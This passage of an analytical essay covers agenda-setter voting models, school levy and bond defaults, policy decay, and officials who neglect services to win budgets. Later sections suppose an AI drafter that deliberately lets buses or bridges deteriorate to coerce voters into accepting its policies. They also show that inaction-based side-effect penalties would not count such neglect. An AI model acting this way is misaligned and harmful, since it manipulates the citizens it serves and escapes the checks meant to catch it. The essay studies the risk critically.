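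The safety net also made it less dangerous to vote no. By May 1989, according to Mathis, 48 districts were relying on it after voters had refused their levies. The schools in these districts stayed open, but some were in poor condition. In Josephine County, a district with 5,600 students had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier. It stopped all school buses for a time, then resumed them only for students living at least five miles away. It had no music, art or physical education teachers and had laid off 65 employees. State officials put it and seven other districts in a new category called "All Options Exhausted".

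It is hard to say how many voters in these districts got what they wanted. Some may have preferred lower taxes even with these consequences, while others may have expected the board to return with a smaller request. The safety net kept the levy from falling, but it did not protect a district from rising prices or a drop in its other income.

The legislature then tried again to improve the default. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)* describes a plan that would have given districts that had spent two years in the safety net a tax base equal to their 1989 levy plus 12.36 percent, or two years of growth at 6 percent. Almost 59 percent of voters rejected it. In November 1990, voters approved Measure 5, a property tax limit that "effectively ended local control of school finance", according to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022). The safety net had lasted only about three years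 before the whole system changed.

### New York's gentler default

New York already had a default that kept schools open. Outside the cities, every district had to hold a budget vote, but a board that lost could adopt a "contingency budget" without voters' approval. This budget covered salaries for teachers and administrators and other "ordinary" expenses, though a district might have to give up extras such as sports matches against other schools. The definition of "ordinary" was flexible enough that some districts could raise their spending and taxes under a contingency budget.

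In Romer and colleagues' data for 1975–76, 22 of the 142 districts that lost their first vote went straight to a contingency budget and 120 tried again. Sixty-five of those won the second vote. In the end, 60 districts were on contingency budgets. After the researchers controlled for residents' demand for schooling, these districts did not spend significantly less than the others.

The setter model predicts this result if contingency budgets were close to what the median voter wanted, so it isn't necessarily evidence against the model. Suppose the median voter wants 100 and the board wants much more. If the default is 95, the board can pass a budget of 105. If the default is 105, no larger budget can pass, so the board adopts the default. Both districts spend 105, though one has an approved budget and the other a contingency budget.

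We can therefore learn little from New York about how a worse default affects spending. Romer and colleagues could not measure the default in districts that passed their budgets, since nobody had to work out what the contingency budget would have been. Their data are more useful for showing how school boards differ in their goals.

| District enrolment | Districts | Average yes share, first vote | Lost first vote | Average yes share, second vote |
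| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 75 | 51.4% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 34 | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 33 | 48.1% |

Budgets in small districts usually passed comfortably, which suggests that their boards could have asked for more but chose not to. In the largest districts, the average first vote was almost evenly split. A district with 10,000 students also spent an estimated 9.6 percent more per pupil than an otherwise similar one with 1,000.

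A close vote may reflect disagreement among voters rather than a greedy board. People in a large district may disagree more about school spending, and then even the median voter's favourite budget will have many opponents. Romer and colleagues had no direct measure of disagreement, so they used enrolment to stand for both disagreement and the board's ambition. They concluded that size affected the vote mainly through disagreement, though their best-fitting model also allowed for more ambitious boards in large districts. Size can also affect the cost of running schools, which could help explain the higher spending.

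Second votes are more revealing. The average second vote was close to 50 percent in districts of every size, whereas a board that had tried to please the median voter and misjudged her should have learned from the defeat and returned with a widely popular budget. Romer and colleagues suggest that boards that lost a first vote were likely to be playing "hardball" with their voters. Even some small districts seem to have had such boards.

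Some New York districts held no budget votes, so researchers can compare them with districts that did to see whether voting restrains spending. Ebdon (2000), in *The effects of voter control on budget outcomes*, found that districts without budget votes spent 5.5 percent more in total than otherwise similar districts with them. This fits a state where a board still has an adequate budget after a defeat, because voters can reject an expensive proposal without closing the schools. The comparison is imperfect because only districts outside the cities had to hold votes, and cities differ from other places in ways that are hard to control for.

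New York later added a tax cap that freezes a district's levy after a second defeat, much as Oregon's safety net did. When a district's costs are rising, a freeze is a worse default than a contingency budget that can grow with them. The setter model therefore predicts that voters will be more willing to approve a given request. But the cap also limits how much boards can request, so a higher pass rate would not by itself show that the threat of a freeze had made voters more willing to approve.

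Romer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if New York kept its default but required more yes votes. Average spending per pupil would fall by about 5 percent with a 60 percent requirement and by about 9 percent with a two-thirds requirement. In one large district whose budget had won only 45 percent of the vote, spending per pupil would fall by 17 and 28 percent, respectively. These figures assume that boards would lower their requests just enough to win the extra votes, and that voters would otherwise behave as before.

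### Bonds for school buildings

In most American states, school districts also need voters' approval to borrow money for buildings by issuing bonds. If voters reject a bond, the district keeps the buildings it has. The choice resembles the one in Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example.

Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, collected data on 7,511 bond votes held in eight states between 1995 and 2017. About 73 percent of the bonds passed. In their model, as in Romer and Rosenthal's, only the district drafts proposals. The district decides whether to propose a bond, how large to make it and what to spend it on.

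The researchers used the ballot texts to sort spending into three types: basic infrastructure such as roofs and plumbing, extra capacity such as classrooms, and upgrades such as laboratories and athletic facilities. They then estimated which kinds of proposals voters and districts preferred. The preferences only partly matched, with voters favouring extra capacity and districts favouring upgrades. A drafter's aims can therefore differ from voters' over what to buy as well as how much to spend, and a single budget figure would not show differences over what to buy.

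A bond proposal can combine things that voters want with things that mainly the district wants. In June 2022, for example, Fremont Union High School District in California asked voters to approve a $275 million bond. A single yes-or-no question covered many projects, including science laboratories, arts facilities, better ventilation and earthquake safety. A resident who cared only about earthquake safety had to accept or reject all of them. The measure needed 55 percent of the vote and won 55.7 percent.

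California required a two-thirds majority for such bonds until 2000, when voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55 percent. In theory, a lower requirement gives the drafter more freedom because it needs to satisfy fewer people. Biasi and colleagues' model predicts that districts will then propose bonds more often and make them less favourable to voters. Voters as a whole may still benefit if the stricter rule was blocking useful projects.

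Their estimates suggest that it was. Without Proposition 39, California's districts would have invested substantially less in school buildings, and student achievement would have grown 19 percent less. House prices would have grown at about the same rate, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra spending was worth its cost. The mix of projects would have changed only slightly. These results come from simulations in unfinished work, and they depend on how well the model captures what voters and districts want. But they show why a rule that makes rejection easier is not automatically better for citizens, since it can also block drafts that most of them would benefit from.

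Biasi and colleagues varied the majority requirement but not the default. In their model, a rejected bond has the same value for every voter, whether the existing school is nearly new or has a leaking roof. The setter model suggests that the school's condition should matter a lot, because a district with a leaking roof should be able to add more athletic facilities to the repair bill and still win. Researchers could test this by combining ballot texts with building inspections.

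State grants can also widen the gap between what a district receives if voters approve a bond and what it receives if they reject it. In May 2026 the Oregon town of Sweet Home voted on a $40 million bond that came with a $12.3 million state matching grant. OSBA (2026), the state's school boards association, reported that voters were approving it by 56 to 44 percent. The money would pay for safety improvements and replace some of the high school's buildings, while the bond tax rate would stay the same. The association also described a growing divide between Oregon districts that can pass bonds or levies and those that cannot because their tax base is too small or voters are unwilling. Districts that cannot pass a bond must keep using their old buildings, which generally need more repairs as they age.

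## Defaults that get worse with time

When voters reject a school bond, the default is to keep using the existing buildings, which get worse the longer the district goes without passing a bond. Boyson and Liu (2024), citing the federal government's audit office, report that 54 percent of American school districts need to update or replace several building systems, such as heating or plumbing.

Laws age too, because the world changes around them. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, call this "policy decay" and give cars as an example. Early twentieth-century traffic rules were not written with cars in mind, and thousands of children died on city streets. Everyone could agree that the rules needed updating, but there were many ways to do it, and the rules that eventually passed favoured drivers over pedestrians.

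### A vote that repeats

Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote, so the quality of their default never changes. Callander and Martin model repeated votes, and quality falls between votes. In their model, a proposer needs a voter's approval. They mainly have in mind Congress and a president with a veto, but the roles match those of the drafter and the decisive voter. Every policy has a position on the disputed question and a quality that both the proposer and the voter value.

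In each round, the existing policy loses some quality, and both players see how much. The drafter then proposes a policy, which the voter accepts or rejects. If she accepts it, it takes effect and becomes the default for the next round. If she rejects it, the old policy stays in force, and its new quality loss adds to any left over from earlier rounds.

Suppose the policy starts at the voter's ideal and works perfectly, so that nothing else can pass. Once it decays at all, both players want a repair, but only the drafter can propose one. The drafter combines the repair with the largest move towards its own ideal that the voter will accept, even though it could offer to restore the old policy exactly.

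Callander and Martin prove that if the same player always drafts and proposals cost nothing, the drafter makes a new proposal every time decay appears. The policy moves towards the drafter's ideal and stays there once it arrives. If decay comes at random, the policy moves in uneven steps but ends in the same place. Since each proposal removes the decay before anyone suffers from it, an observer would see a well-maintained policy and a voter who keeps conceding for no obvious reason.

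### The ratchet in numbers

In the running example, the decisive voter's ideal is 100 and the drafter's ideal is 170. Suppose the default is at 100 and its quality loss grows by 100 a year. If the first vote comes after four years, the quality loss is 400 and the drafter can pass a policy at 120. If it comes after nine years, the drafter can pass one at 130.

Now suppose there is a vote every four years. Assume that each approval fully restores quality, after which the policy again loses 100 a year. Assume also that voters look only one vote ahead, comparing the draft with the default and ignoring how today's result will affect later votes. If x is the current policy, the next draft to pass is

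100 + √((x − 100)² + 400),

or 170 if that is lower.

| Year of vote | Default's position | Its quality loss | Draft that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 120 |
| 8 | 120 | 400 | 128 |
| 12 | 128 | 400 | 135 |
| 16 | 135 | 400 | 140 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured quality loss on this scale. In this example, each repair wears off within four years, but the concession made in exchange for it stays in the default, so concessions accumulate. At this rate, the drafter reaches 170 at the thirteenth vote.

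The decisive voter gains nothing from any of these repairs. With the policy at 140, which is 40 from her ideal, her dissatisfaction is 1,600. If she had rejected every draft and kept the original policy for sixteen years, its quality loss would also have been 1,600. The buses run well, but she dislikes the timetable so much that she would be just as happy with her own timetable and a badly neglected fleet.

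Here too, the size of the majority is a poor guide. Drafts pass narrowly while the policy is moving, but once it reaches 170, the drafter proposes only repairs, and everyone supports them.

Callander and Martin find that far-sighted voters follow the same path as short-sighted ones if each unit of decay always does the same harm. A permanent compromise could make both the voter and the drafter better off, because people whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of a policy's distance from their ideal prefer a steady policy to one that moves around the same average. But the voter would have to concede more at the start in return for the drafter's promise to stop later, and she has no reason to believe that promise because the next round of decay would give the drafter a chance to break it.

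### Whether it pays to wait

In the example, a drafter gains nothing by letting a policy decay and then making one large demand. If it waited sixteen years before holding its first vote, it would still get 140, but it would miss the gains it could have made in years 4, 8 and 12. If it cared about the bus service, it would also suffer from the decay.

A drafter has more reason to wait if votes are expensive. When Callander and Martin add a fixed cost for each proposal, the drafter lets decay build up until the gain is worth the cost. If the cost is high enough, it waits until a single vote can move the policy all the way to the drafter's ideal. An AI system could make drafting very cheap, but a town would still have to pay for the vote.

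A drafter may also wait if damage accelerates, as it does when water from a leaking roof reaches the wiring. Suppose four years of neglect lowered a policy's quality by 1,000, while a policy repaired every year lost only 100 between repairs. Yearly votes would move the policy to 120 by the fourth year, but a single vote after four years of neglect would move it to about 132.

The remaining reason for delay is disagreement about how bad things are. If the voter sees decay before the drafter does, the drafter must guess how much she will concede, and she rejects some of its proposals. Rejection is more likely when the accumulated decay is small, so a slow problem can grow for years while a sudden crisis gets a quick response. The voter does at least as well as she would if both players saw the decay at the same time. If the drafter sees it first, she loses this advantage and every proposal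 passes. An AI system that both drafted policy and monitored the service would probably notice problems before citizens did, though the model was not designed for such a system.

Politicians sometimes recommend waiting. Callander and Martin (2024), in an earlier version of *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, quote a tweet in which Donald Trump proposed to "let ObamaCare fail" before agreeing on a replacement. Callander told Waikar (2017), in *Why Politicians Have Incentives to Let Outdated Policies Linger*, that Republicans were trying to use the health care law's decay to move policy to the right. That effort had not succeeded by June 2017, partly because Republicans disagreed among themselves. The example fits the model, but the parties might have failed to agree on repairs even if neither had hoped to gain from delay.

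### Blame and obstruction

Voters may blame whoever is in charge when a service deteriorates. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure* (Bodere, Brancaccio and Kang, 2026) studies this in California's drinking water systems, where local officials decide whether to invest and residents pay through higher water rates. When local elections moved to the same dates as larger elections, contamination fell and stayed lower. Investment also responded more strongly to new federal and state funding where elections were more competitive. The results suggest that officials neglect a service less when they might lose their jobs over it, although these officials were not drafting proposals for an approve-or-reject vote.

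Blame can also give a rival a reason to block repairs. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025), two parties bargain over a policy that decays by a random amount each round. The party in power proposes a repaired policy at a position of its choice. In the main version, if the opposition rejects the proposal, the decay remains and the opposition takes over as drafter. Callander and Martin assume that voters punish the party in power for the decay even though the opposition blocked the repair.

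The opposition then weighs the harm of living with decay against the value of drafting the next proposal. If the decay is severe, the opposition usually accepts a repair that moves policy away from its own ideal. If the decay is mild, the party in power may have to make a concession to stay in power. But when policy is already close to the opposition's ideal, the party in power has little left to concede, so the opposition obstructs by rejecting the repair and takes power.

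Callander and Martin compare this with the border security bill that Republicans in the US Senate blocked in 2024. The bill contained major concessions to Republicans, whose negotiator had helped write it. Their support collapsed after Trump argued that passing it would help Joe Biden in the coming election.

The threat of losing power changes where policy goes. In the simulations, policy never settles at either party's ideal and spends much of its time near the middle. When policy is at the drafter's own ideal, the drafter has to make concessions in more than 94 percent of cases. It makes up for them with occasional large gains when decay is severe.

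This protection depends on the drafter being replaceable. Citizens may well blame an AI drafter for a failing bus service, but if it alone writes the next draft after a no vote, the version with a fixed drafter fits better. The AI's designers could train it to care about service quality, which would give it a reason to repair the buses promptly. That alone would not stop the ratchet, because the drafter in the example gets its way without letting the service fail.

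### Buses that wear out

So far, quality has been separate from the disputed question. But people often disagree about how many schools to build or buses to buy, and the schools and buses themselves wear out.

Suppose the town has 100 buses, which is the number the decisive voter wants, and a tenth of the fleet wears out each year. Rejecting a purchase would leave 90 buses, so a drafter that wants a huge fleet can get 110. The next year 99 of those are left, and the drafter can get at most 101. The year after that, 91 are left and the drafter can get 109. If voters look only one vote ahead, the swings shrink and the fleet settles at about 105. Unlike the ratchet, this process limits the fleet's growth, because a large purchase leaves voters with a better default the following year.

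Barseghyan and Coate (2014), in *Bureaucrats, voters, and public investment*, study the general problem of a bureaucrat who always proposes the largest investment the voter will support. The stock of the public good settles, or nearly settles, above the voter's ideal, though in some cases it keeps alternating between two levels. In the bus example the default settles at about 95, but Barseghyan and Coate find cases where even the default exceeds what the voter would choose.

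Voters may approve more investment even when they already have too much, partly to protect themselves against the bureaucrat's next proposal. Coate (2013) shows this in *Evaluating Durable Public Good Provision using Housing Prices*, with a related model where residents look ahead. A larger stock leaves residents less exposed to the next proposal, so they may buy more buses than they need so that they can refuse a bad offer next year.

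Coate's model also casts doubt on a common test, in which economists conclude that a district has too few school facilities if house prices rise after voters approve a bond. In the model, the bureaucrat asks for so much that residents are indifferent between approving and rejecting the bond, so house prices are the same either way. Economists using the test would then conclude that the right level of investment lies between the two outcomes, when both could be too high. The test does work if residents assume that the current level of provision will last forever.

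### Change without a vote

The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls change that comes from not updating a rule "policy drift". Callander and Martin use an example from his work with Paul Pierson in which a minimum wage set in dollars buys less every year as prices rise. Unlike decay, drift benefits some people. Low-wage workers lose what their employers gain, so the employers have no reason to agree to an update. In the notation used earlier, decay increases the quality loss D, while drift moves the default's position p.

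Suppose the default is last year's budget in dollars, as under Oregon's safety net, and prices rise by 3 percent a year. A budget worth 100 today will be worth about 74 after ten years without a new approval. A drafter that wants 170 could then win a vote for almost 126.

A drafter that wanted to spend less than citizens do could get its way without a vote. If its ideal were 70, it could propose nothing for twelve years while inflation reduced the budget's real value to that level. Most voters might want the old budget back, but only the drafter could put it on the ballot. If inflation then threatened to push spending below 70, the drafter could propose to hold it there, and the decisive voter would accept because the default was even lower. The only recorded vote in all those years would show a majority for the drafter's ideal. An AI with the sole right to propose policy could do the same.

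### Indexing and upkeep

Indexing a default means adjusting it automatically as prices or other conditions change. The United States does this with Social Security pensions, which rise with inflation. Indexing can be hard even for inflation, which is unusually easy to measure, because experts still disagree about which price index to use.

The choice of index could matter a lot in the bus town. Suppose general prices rise by 3 percent a year but the cost of running buses rises by 5 percent. After ten years, a budget frozen in dollars would buy only 61 percent of the original service, and a drafter that wanted more spending could pass a budget that bought about 139 percent. A budget indexed to general prices would buy about 82 percent and limit the drafter to about 118 percent. Indexing to the cost of running buses would keep the default at 100 percent, but the town would have to pay whatever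 the bus company charged, unless the index were based on costs the company could not control.

An index can also raise the default too far. If half the passengers switched to bicycles, the decisive voter might want to spend much less on buses, but a drafter that liked large budgets could leave the indexed default in place. In a separate model, Coate considers a voter who sets a spending limit before she knows exactly how much she will want to spend. Officials need her approval to exceed it. Limits on how fast spending can grow serve her better than caps at a fixed share of the community's income.

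Indexing preserves the value of a payment, but it does not keep the buses in repair. A town could set aside money for repairs and assign them to a body that does not need the drafter's permission. Suppose this removed three quarters of each year's quality loss. After four years the loss would be 100 instead of 400, and the drafter could pass 110 instead of 120. The drafter's gain would fall only by half, because it is proportional to the square root of the loss. Under repeated votes, however, the ratchet would take four times as long to reach any given point.

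Whoever controls the agenda may not want such a body to exist. Callander and Martin suggest that legislators could gain from making agencies too rigid to repair decayed policies, because repairs would remove the legislators' bargaining power. They offer this as a possible explanation for inefficient agencies but do not test it against other explanations. A duty to maintain everything also has drawbacks. Bodere and colleagues find that uniform mandates for water systems reduce overall welfare, and that the systems that take up subsidies are not always those where investment would do the most good.

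Some outdated policies cannot be updated without deciding who will benefit. Callander and Martin mention twentieth-century copyright laws, whose writers did not anticipate that companies would train language models on protected works. A court could not use an index to work out how much those companies should pay authors, if anything. Similarly, a maintenance fund could keep the town's buses running, but someone would still have to decide whether driverless taxis may use the bus lane. If the town lets an AI drafter make such decisions as routine maintenance, the drafter can change policy without asking voters. If the town requires a vote on each one, the drafter can again ask for something in return for the update.

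## Drafters who can make the default worse

In the setter model, the drafter cannot change the default. An AI system could change it, however, if the system drafted a town's transport policy, scheduled repairs to the town's buses and decided when residents vote.

A drafter that can make the default worse can create the quality loss that it then offers to remove. Suppose the current policy is at the decisive voter's ideal of 100 and works perfectly, so that no other draft can pass. If the drafter lets the service deteriorate until the quality loss reaches 25, it can pass a policy at 105. Causing extra decay therefore wins the drafter concessions, whereas merely waiting gained it nothing when decay was steady.

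### Neglect, delay and the Washington Monument

The simplest way to make the default worse is to withhold repairs. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, the highway department could win a more expensive replacement if it stopped painting the old steel. Its inspectors could then truthfully report that the old bridge was failing.

A drafter that controls the calendar can also wait until a rejection would leave no time to arrange an alternative. Suppose having no buses would be as bad for the decisive voter as a quality loss of 1,600. In June, six months before the bus contract ends, she thinks that after a rejection the council would have a three-in-four chance of arranging exactly the service she wants. Her expected quality loss from voting no is a quarter of 1,600, or 400, so she will accept a draft of up to 120. In December the council has no time left, so she will accept up to 140. If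 nobody but the drafter could arrange a new service, she would accept up to 140 in June too, and the drafter would gain nothing by waiting.

A manager whose budget shrinks can often choose which service the public loses. In 1969, George Hartzog, director of the US National Park Service, responded to budget cuts by closing the Washington Monument two days a week. According to WORLD's *Cut and dried* (2013), the public was outraged, Congress restored the money, and so many officials copied Hartzog that the tactic became known as "Washington Monument Syndrome". In *Washington Monument Syndrome (Washington Monument Strategy)*, Popik describes closures across the national parks, including the Monument, and finds the name in print only from the mid-1970s. Hartzog may therefore have singled out the Monument less than the popular story suggests.

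A rule that sets the default as a sum of money does not prevent this tactic. Two budgets of the same size can fund very different services, and the manager can choose the one that cuts the services people would miss most.

Managers can also do the opposite and make cuts that people overlook. Outdoor Life's *As National Parks Face Budget Cuts* reports that most American national parks stayed open during the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025, with nobody at the fee booths, and that the parks have fewer people to do maintenance. Visitors notice a locked gate at once but may not notice a neglected water pipe for years. A drafter that wants a larger budget gains from cuts that people notice, while one that wants to spend less gains from cuts they don't. A town that relied on residents' complaints to detect neglect would miss the less visible cuts.

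### When the drafter also runs the service

The best evidence that people who run a service will worsen it for political reasons comes from the police. In July 2020, New York's city council voted to cut the police budget by $1 billion. Wirsching (2022), in *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents*, used more than nine million emergency calls to test whether officers then responded more slowly in the districts of council members who had supported the cut.

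To account for changes in traffic or in where people lived, Wirsching compared districts whose members had backed the cut with districts whose members had opposed it, and compared police calls with medical calls answered by the fire department, whose budget had risen. In the districts of members who backed the cut, police response times grew by about a minute and a half relative to the fire department's. The slowdown came mainly from calls where officers have more discretion, such as alarms and vehicle accidents.

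Officers may have been retaliating rather than bargaining, but the delays were concentrated in the districts of members who were not affected by term limits, which makes more sense if officers wanted to influence an election. The police department also differs from an AI drafter because it did not write the budget that the council voted on. Still, the study shows that people can use control over a service as political leverage, and an AI drafter that ran the service would have the same opportunity.

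*Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2025) models why this can work even when voters suspect it. After a politician introduces a reform, staff who dislike it can secretly do their jobs badly. Voters see that the service is poor but cannot tell whether to blame the reform or the staff. Staff have the most to gain when voters are torn between the reform and the old policy, since a small change in the service can then change the election result. Sabotage achieves little if voters already strongly favor or oppose the reform.

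Heo and Wirsching give the example of the campaign to recall Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney. Residents complained that the police were not responding to crime and were blaming Boudin for it. After voters removed him, the police quickly began making more stops and arrests.

In Heo and Wirsching's model, sabotage changes votes because people may misread its cause, but in the setter model an AI drafter's sabotage can work even when everyone knows the cause. A resident who knows that the drafter let the bus service deteriorate must still choose between its draft and the deteriorated service. If the drafter expected enough residents to punish it by voting no, it might maintain the buses. But each of those residents would have to accept bad service in order to punish it.

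### What cities cut under tax limits

Many American states limit how much local governments can collect in property tax, and some let a city's voters override the limit. This gives officials a reason to make the limit's effects look bad. In *The Local Response to Tax Limitation Measures*, Figlio and O'Sullivan (2001) looked at which jobs cities cut to test whether officials do this.

Suppose a city spends $8 million on services such as policing and $2 million on administration, and a tax limit costs it $1 million. Residents lose a tenth of their services if the city cuts everything by the same proportion, but an eighth if it takes the whole million from services. In the second case, voters face a worse default for the same loss of revenue, and they may think that an extra tax dollar buys more policing than it does.

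Figlio and O'Sullivan found that cities whose voters could override the limit tended to make relatively large cuts to service staff, such as teachers and uniformed police officers, and relatively small cuts to administration. This pattern was most common in cities run by an appointed city manager rather than a strong elected mayor.

Cities have innocent reasons to spare administrators, since they need a payroll office whether they employ 90 police officers or 100. But those reasons apply equally where voters cannot override the limit, so they do not by themselves explain why the pattern is associated with the override option. States did not assign override options at random, however, and places that have them may differ in other ways. Staff numbers also cannot show what officials intended or whether the tactic succeeded, since a city could lay off police officers and still lose the vote.

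Evidence from schools is mixed. In *Do State Governments Matter*, Downes reviews studies of tax limits and reports that California's school administrators tried to protect core academic subjects. They cut course variety and pupil-services staff instead, which is nearly the reverse of the Washington Monument tactic. But researchers found no sign that schools cut administration, in California or in a national comparison. Officials also cut spending on buildings and equipment early, which can make the default worse several years later even if nobody intends it.

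Tax limits lowered students' mathematics scores by 1 to 7 percent in one national study that Downes reviews. He notes that limits may hurt students more than the lost money would, because they give officials less reason to be efficient. *School Finance Reforms, Tax Limits, and Student Performance* (Downes and Figlio, 1997) describes how this could happen. Administrators who want larger budgets, and who know more than outsiders about how to use money well, may let results fall and then cite the fall as a reason for more money. Lower scores are consistent with this, but they could also have come from schools that did their best with less money.

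### Is neglect a threat?

When officials close a monument to get their money back, people often call it a threat or blackmail. Whether that is fair depends on the baseline, the state of affairs against which we judge the drafter's conduct. Suppose an AI drafter tells the town that it will repair the bridge if voters approve its transport plan. If the baseline is a bridge in good repair, the drafter is threatening to leave people worse off, but if the baseline is a bridge that nobody repairs, the drafter is making an offer.

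The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard test for telling threats from offers in a 1969 essay on coercion. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than you would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it would leave you better off. "Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose the drafter will repair a bridge only if citizens accept its policy. If it has repaired the bridge every spring, as it should, the proposal is a threat in both senses. If it stopped five years ago, people may now predict no repairs, which would make the proposal an offer in the first sense, but it is still a threat in the second because the drafter owes them the repairs.

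Nozick addressed this problem with the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. The slave would normally be beaten, but morality requires the owner not to beat him. Nozick took as the baseline whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. By the same reasoning, the residents' baseline is the bridge in good repair.

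Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, objected that what is normal is too unstable to serve as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out what the person making the proposal would contribute. On this baseline, the drafter's proposal looks like an offer if nobody else would repair the bridge, but not if another department would have done the work.

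Others judge a proposal by what the recipient is owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists several such accounts, including Alan Wertheimer's, and adds that he accepts different baselines for different purposes. This approach handles long neglect much better than one based on what usually happens, which would let a drafter turn a threat into an offer by neglecting the bridge until people got used to it. But someone must first decide what the drafter owes, and residents who disagree about how well it should maintain the bridge will also disagree about whether it has threatened them.

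A drafter that quietly omits upkeep never tells anyone that repairs depend on the vote. Many accounts of coercion require the coercer to make a demand and intend the victim to understand it, so under them silent neglect would not count as a threat, whatever the baseline. Yet the decisive voter would accept the same drafts as if the drafter had threatened her openly.

Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts accounts of coercion that look at how the victim's situation changes with accounts that focus on the coercer. Under the second approach, the town might ask what power the drafter has over the buses and bridges and how it uses that power to win votes. It can find much of the answer in repair logs and budgets. A rule that only banned threats would not cover a drafter that made the default worse without threatening to.

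### Power that the drafter does not use

Suppose the drafter maintains everything properly but could choose to stop at any time. Pettit would say the residents are still unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because he can make his own choices only as long as the master stays kind.

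The practical worry is that residents who know the drafter controls the repair schedule may approve its drafts to stay on good terms with it. The drafter, rather than the citizens, would then have the final say over policy. It would never need to neglect any repairs, so nobody would find any neglect to complain about.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master is certain never to interfere, his power takes away few of the other person's options. People who hold back for fear of annoying him do so because there is some chance he will act. Almost everyone also has some power to harm others, so counting every unused power as a loss of freedom could mean that nobody is free.

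Pettit's theory allows some people to hold power over others, however, as long as those subject to it can control it, for example through a duty of upkeep that residents can enforce in court. Carter and Kramer's reply is also harder to apply to an AI drafter, because nobody has a long record from which to estimate how likely it is to neglect the buses. A town could reasonably spend something to remove the power without first deciding who is right about freedom, but how much it should spend depends on how likely neglect is.

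### Baselines from AI research

AI researchers face a similar problem when they try to stop a system from causing damage while it pursues a goal. They can subtract a penalty from the system's score according to how much the world differs from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the system began.
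- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had acted as it did until now and then done nothing at the current step.

Suppose a bridge can carry 40 tonnes when an AI system takes over the roads. After five years, ageing would reduce that to 38 tonnes with proper upkeep, or 20 without upkeep. The table shows how much lost capacity would be attributed to the system under each baseline. The last row adds a baseline that Krakovna and colleagues do not use, the bridge's condition if the system had followed an agreed upkeep schedule.

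| Baseline | Loss attributed to a system that neglects the bridge | Loss attributed to a system that maintains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 20 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed upkeep schedule | 18 tonnes | 0 |

Under both inaction baselines, neglecting the bridge counts as harmless because it is the same as doing nothing. Stepwise inaction restarts the comparison each year from the bridge's current condition, so it leaves out earlier neglect.

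The starting-state baseline does detect the neglect, but it also counts ordinary ageing and changes that other people make. A system with this baseline therefore has a reason to prevent change. If residents decided to close the bridge to lorries, for example, it might try to stop them.

The researchers had good reason to use inaction, since they were mainly worried about systems that break things by acting, and doing nothing was usually safe in their small simulated worlds. They developed the stepwise version to deal with a flaw in the ordinary one. Suppose a system earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so the system can collect the reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back. A road system with the same penalty could repair a bridge and later let it fail.

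The choice of what to measure matters too. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise both gains and losses in a system's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. If some of those goals involved moving goods across the river, such a penalty could discourage the system from maintaining the bridge.

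The upkeep schedule works better here for the same reason that a baseline of what is owed works better against long neglect. But people have to write the schedule, because the system cannot discover it by predicting what would happen if it did nothing. Renewing maintenance contracts automatically can also make the inaction baselines useful, since the system would have to act to stop the repairs. Doing nothing would leave the bridge able to carry 38 tonnes, so cancelling the contracts would count as a loss of 18 tonnes.

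### Would the drafter gain by controlling the default?

A baseline can measure damage after it has happened, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check beforehand whether a system has an incentive to cause it. The method uses a diagram in which arrows connect the system's decision, the variables it can influence and the score it tries to maximise. In the paper's terms, the system may have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the variable, to its score.

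The exact definition compares two cases. Take the best decision the system can make, and let U be its score. Now suppose that the variable X had responded as if the system had made some other decision d, while the direct effects of its actual decision stayed the same. The system has a control incentive over X if, for some d,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

In other words, its decision affects its score partly by changing X.

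Here X is the condition of the default. The town's diagram has a path from the drafter's decision about upkeep to the condition of the buses, then to the drafts voters will accept, the policy that passes and the drafter's score. Suppose the drafter wants a policy at 170, neglects the buses until their quality loss is 25, and passes a policy at 105. If the buses had stayed in good condition despite its decision, it could have passed only a policy at 100. Its score would have been different, so it has a control incentive over the default.

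The test does not show whether the incentive is dangerous. A drafter that repairs buses because it wants them to be reliable also has a control incentive over them. A path in the diagram only shows that an incentive is possible, and we need to know the drafter's aims to tell whether the incentive is to repair the buses or neglect them. The basic test also covers a single decision, whereas our drafter decides on upkeep first and writes a draft later. To apply the test, we have to treat the drafting rule as fixed.

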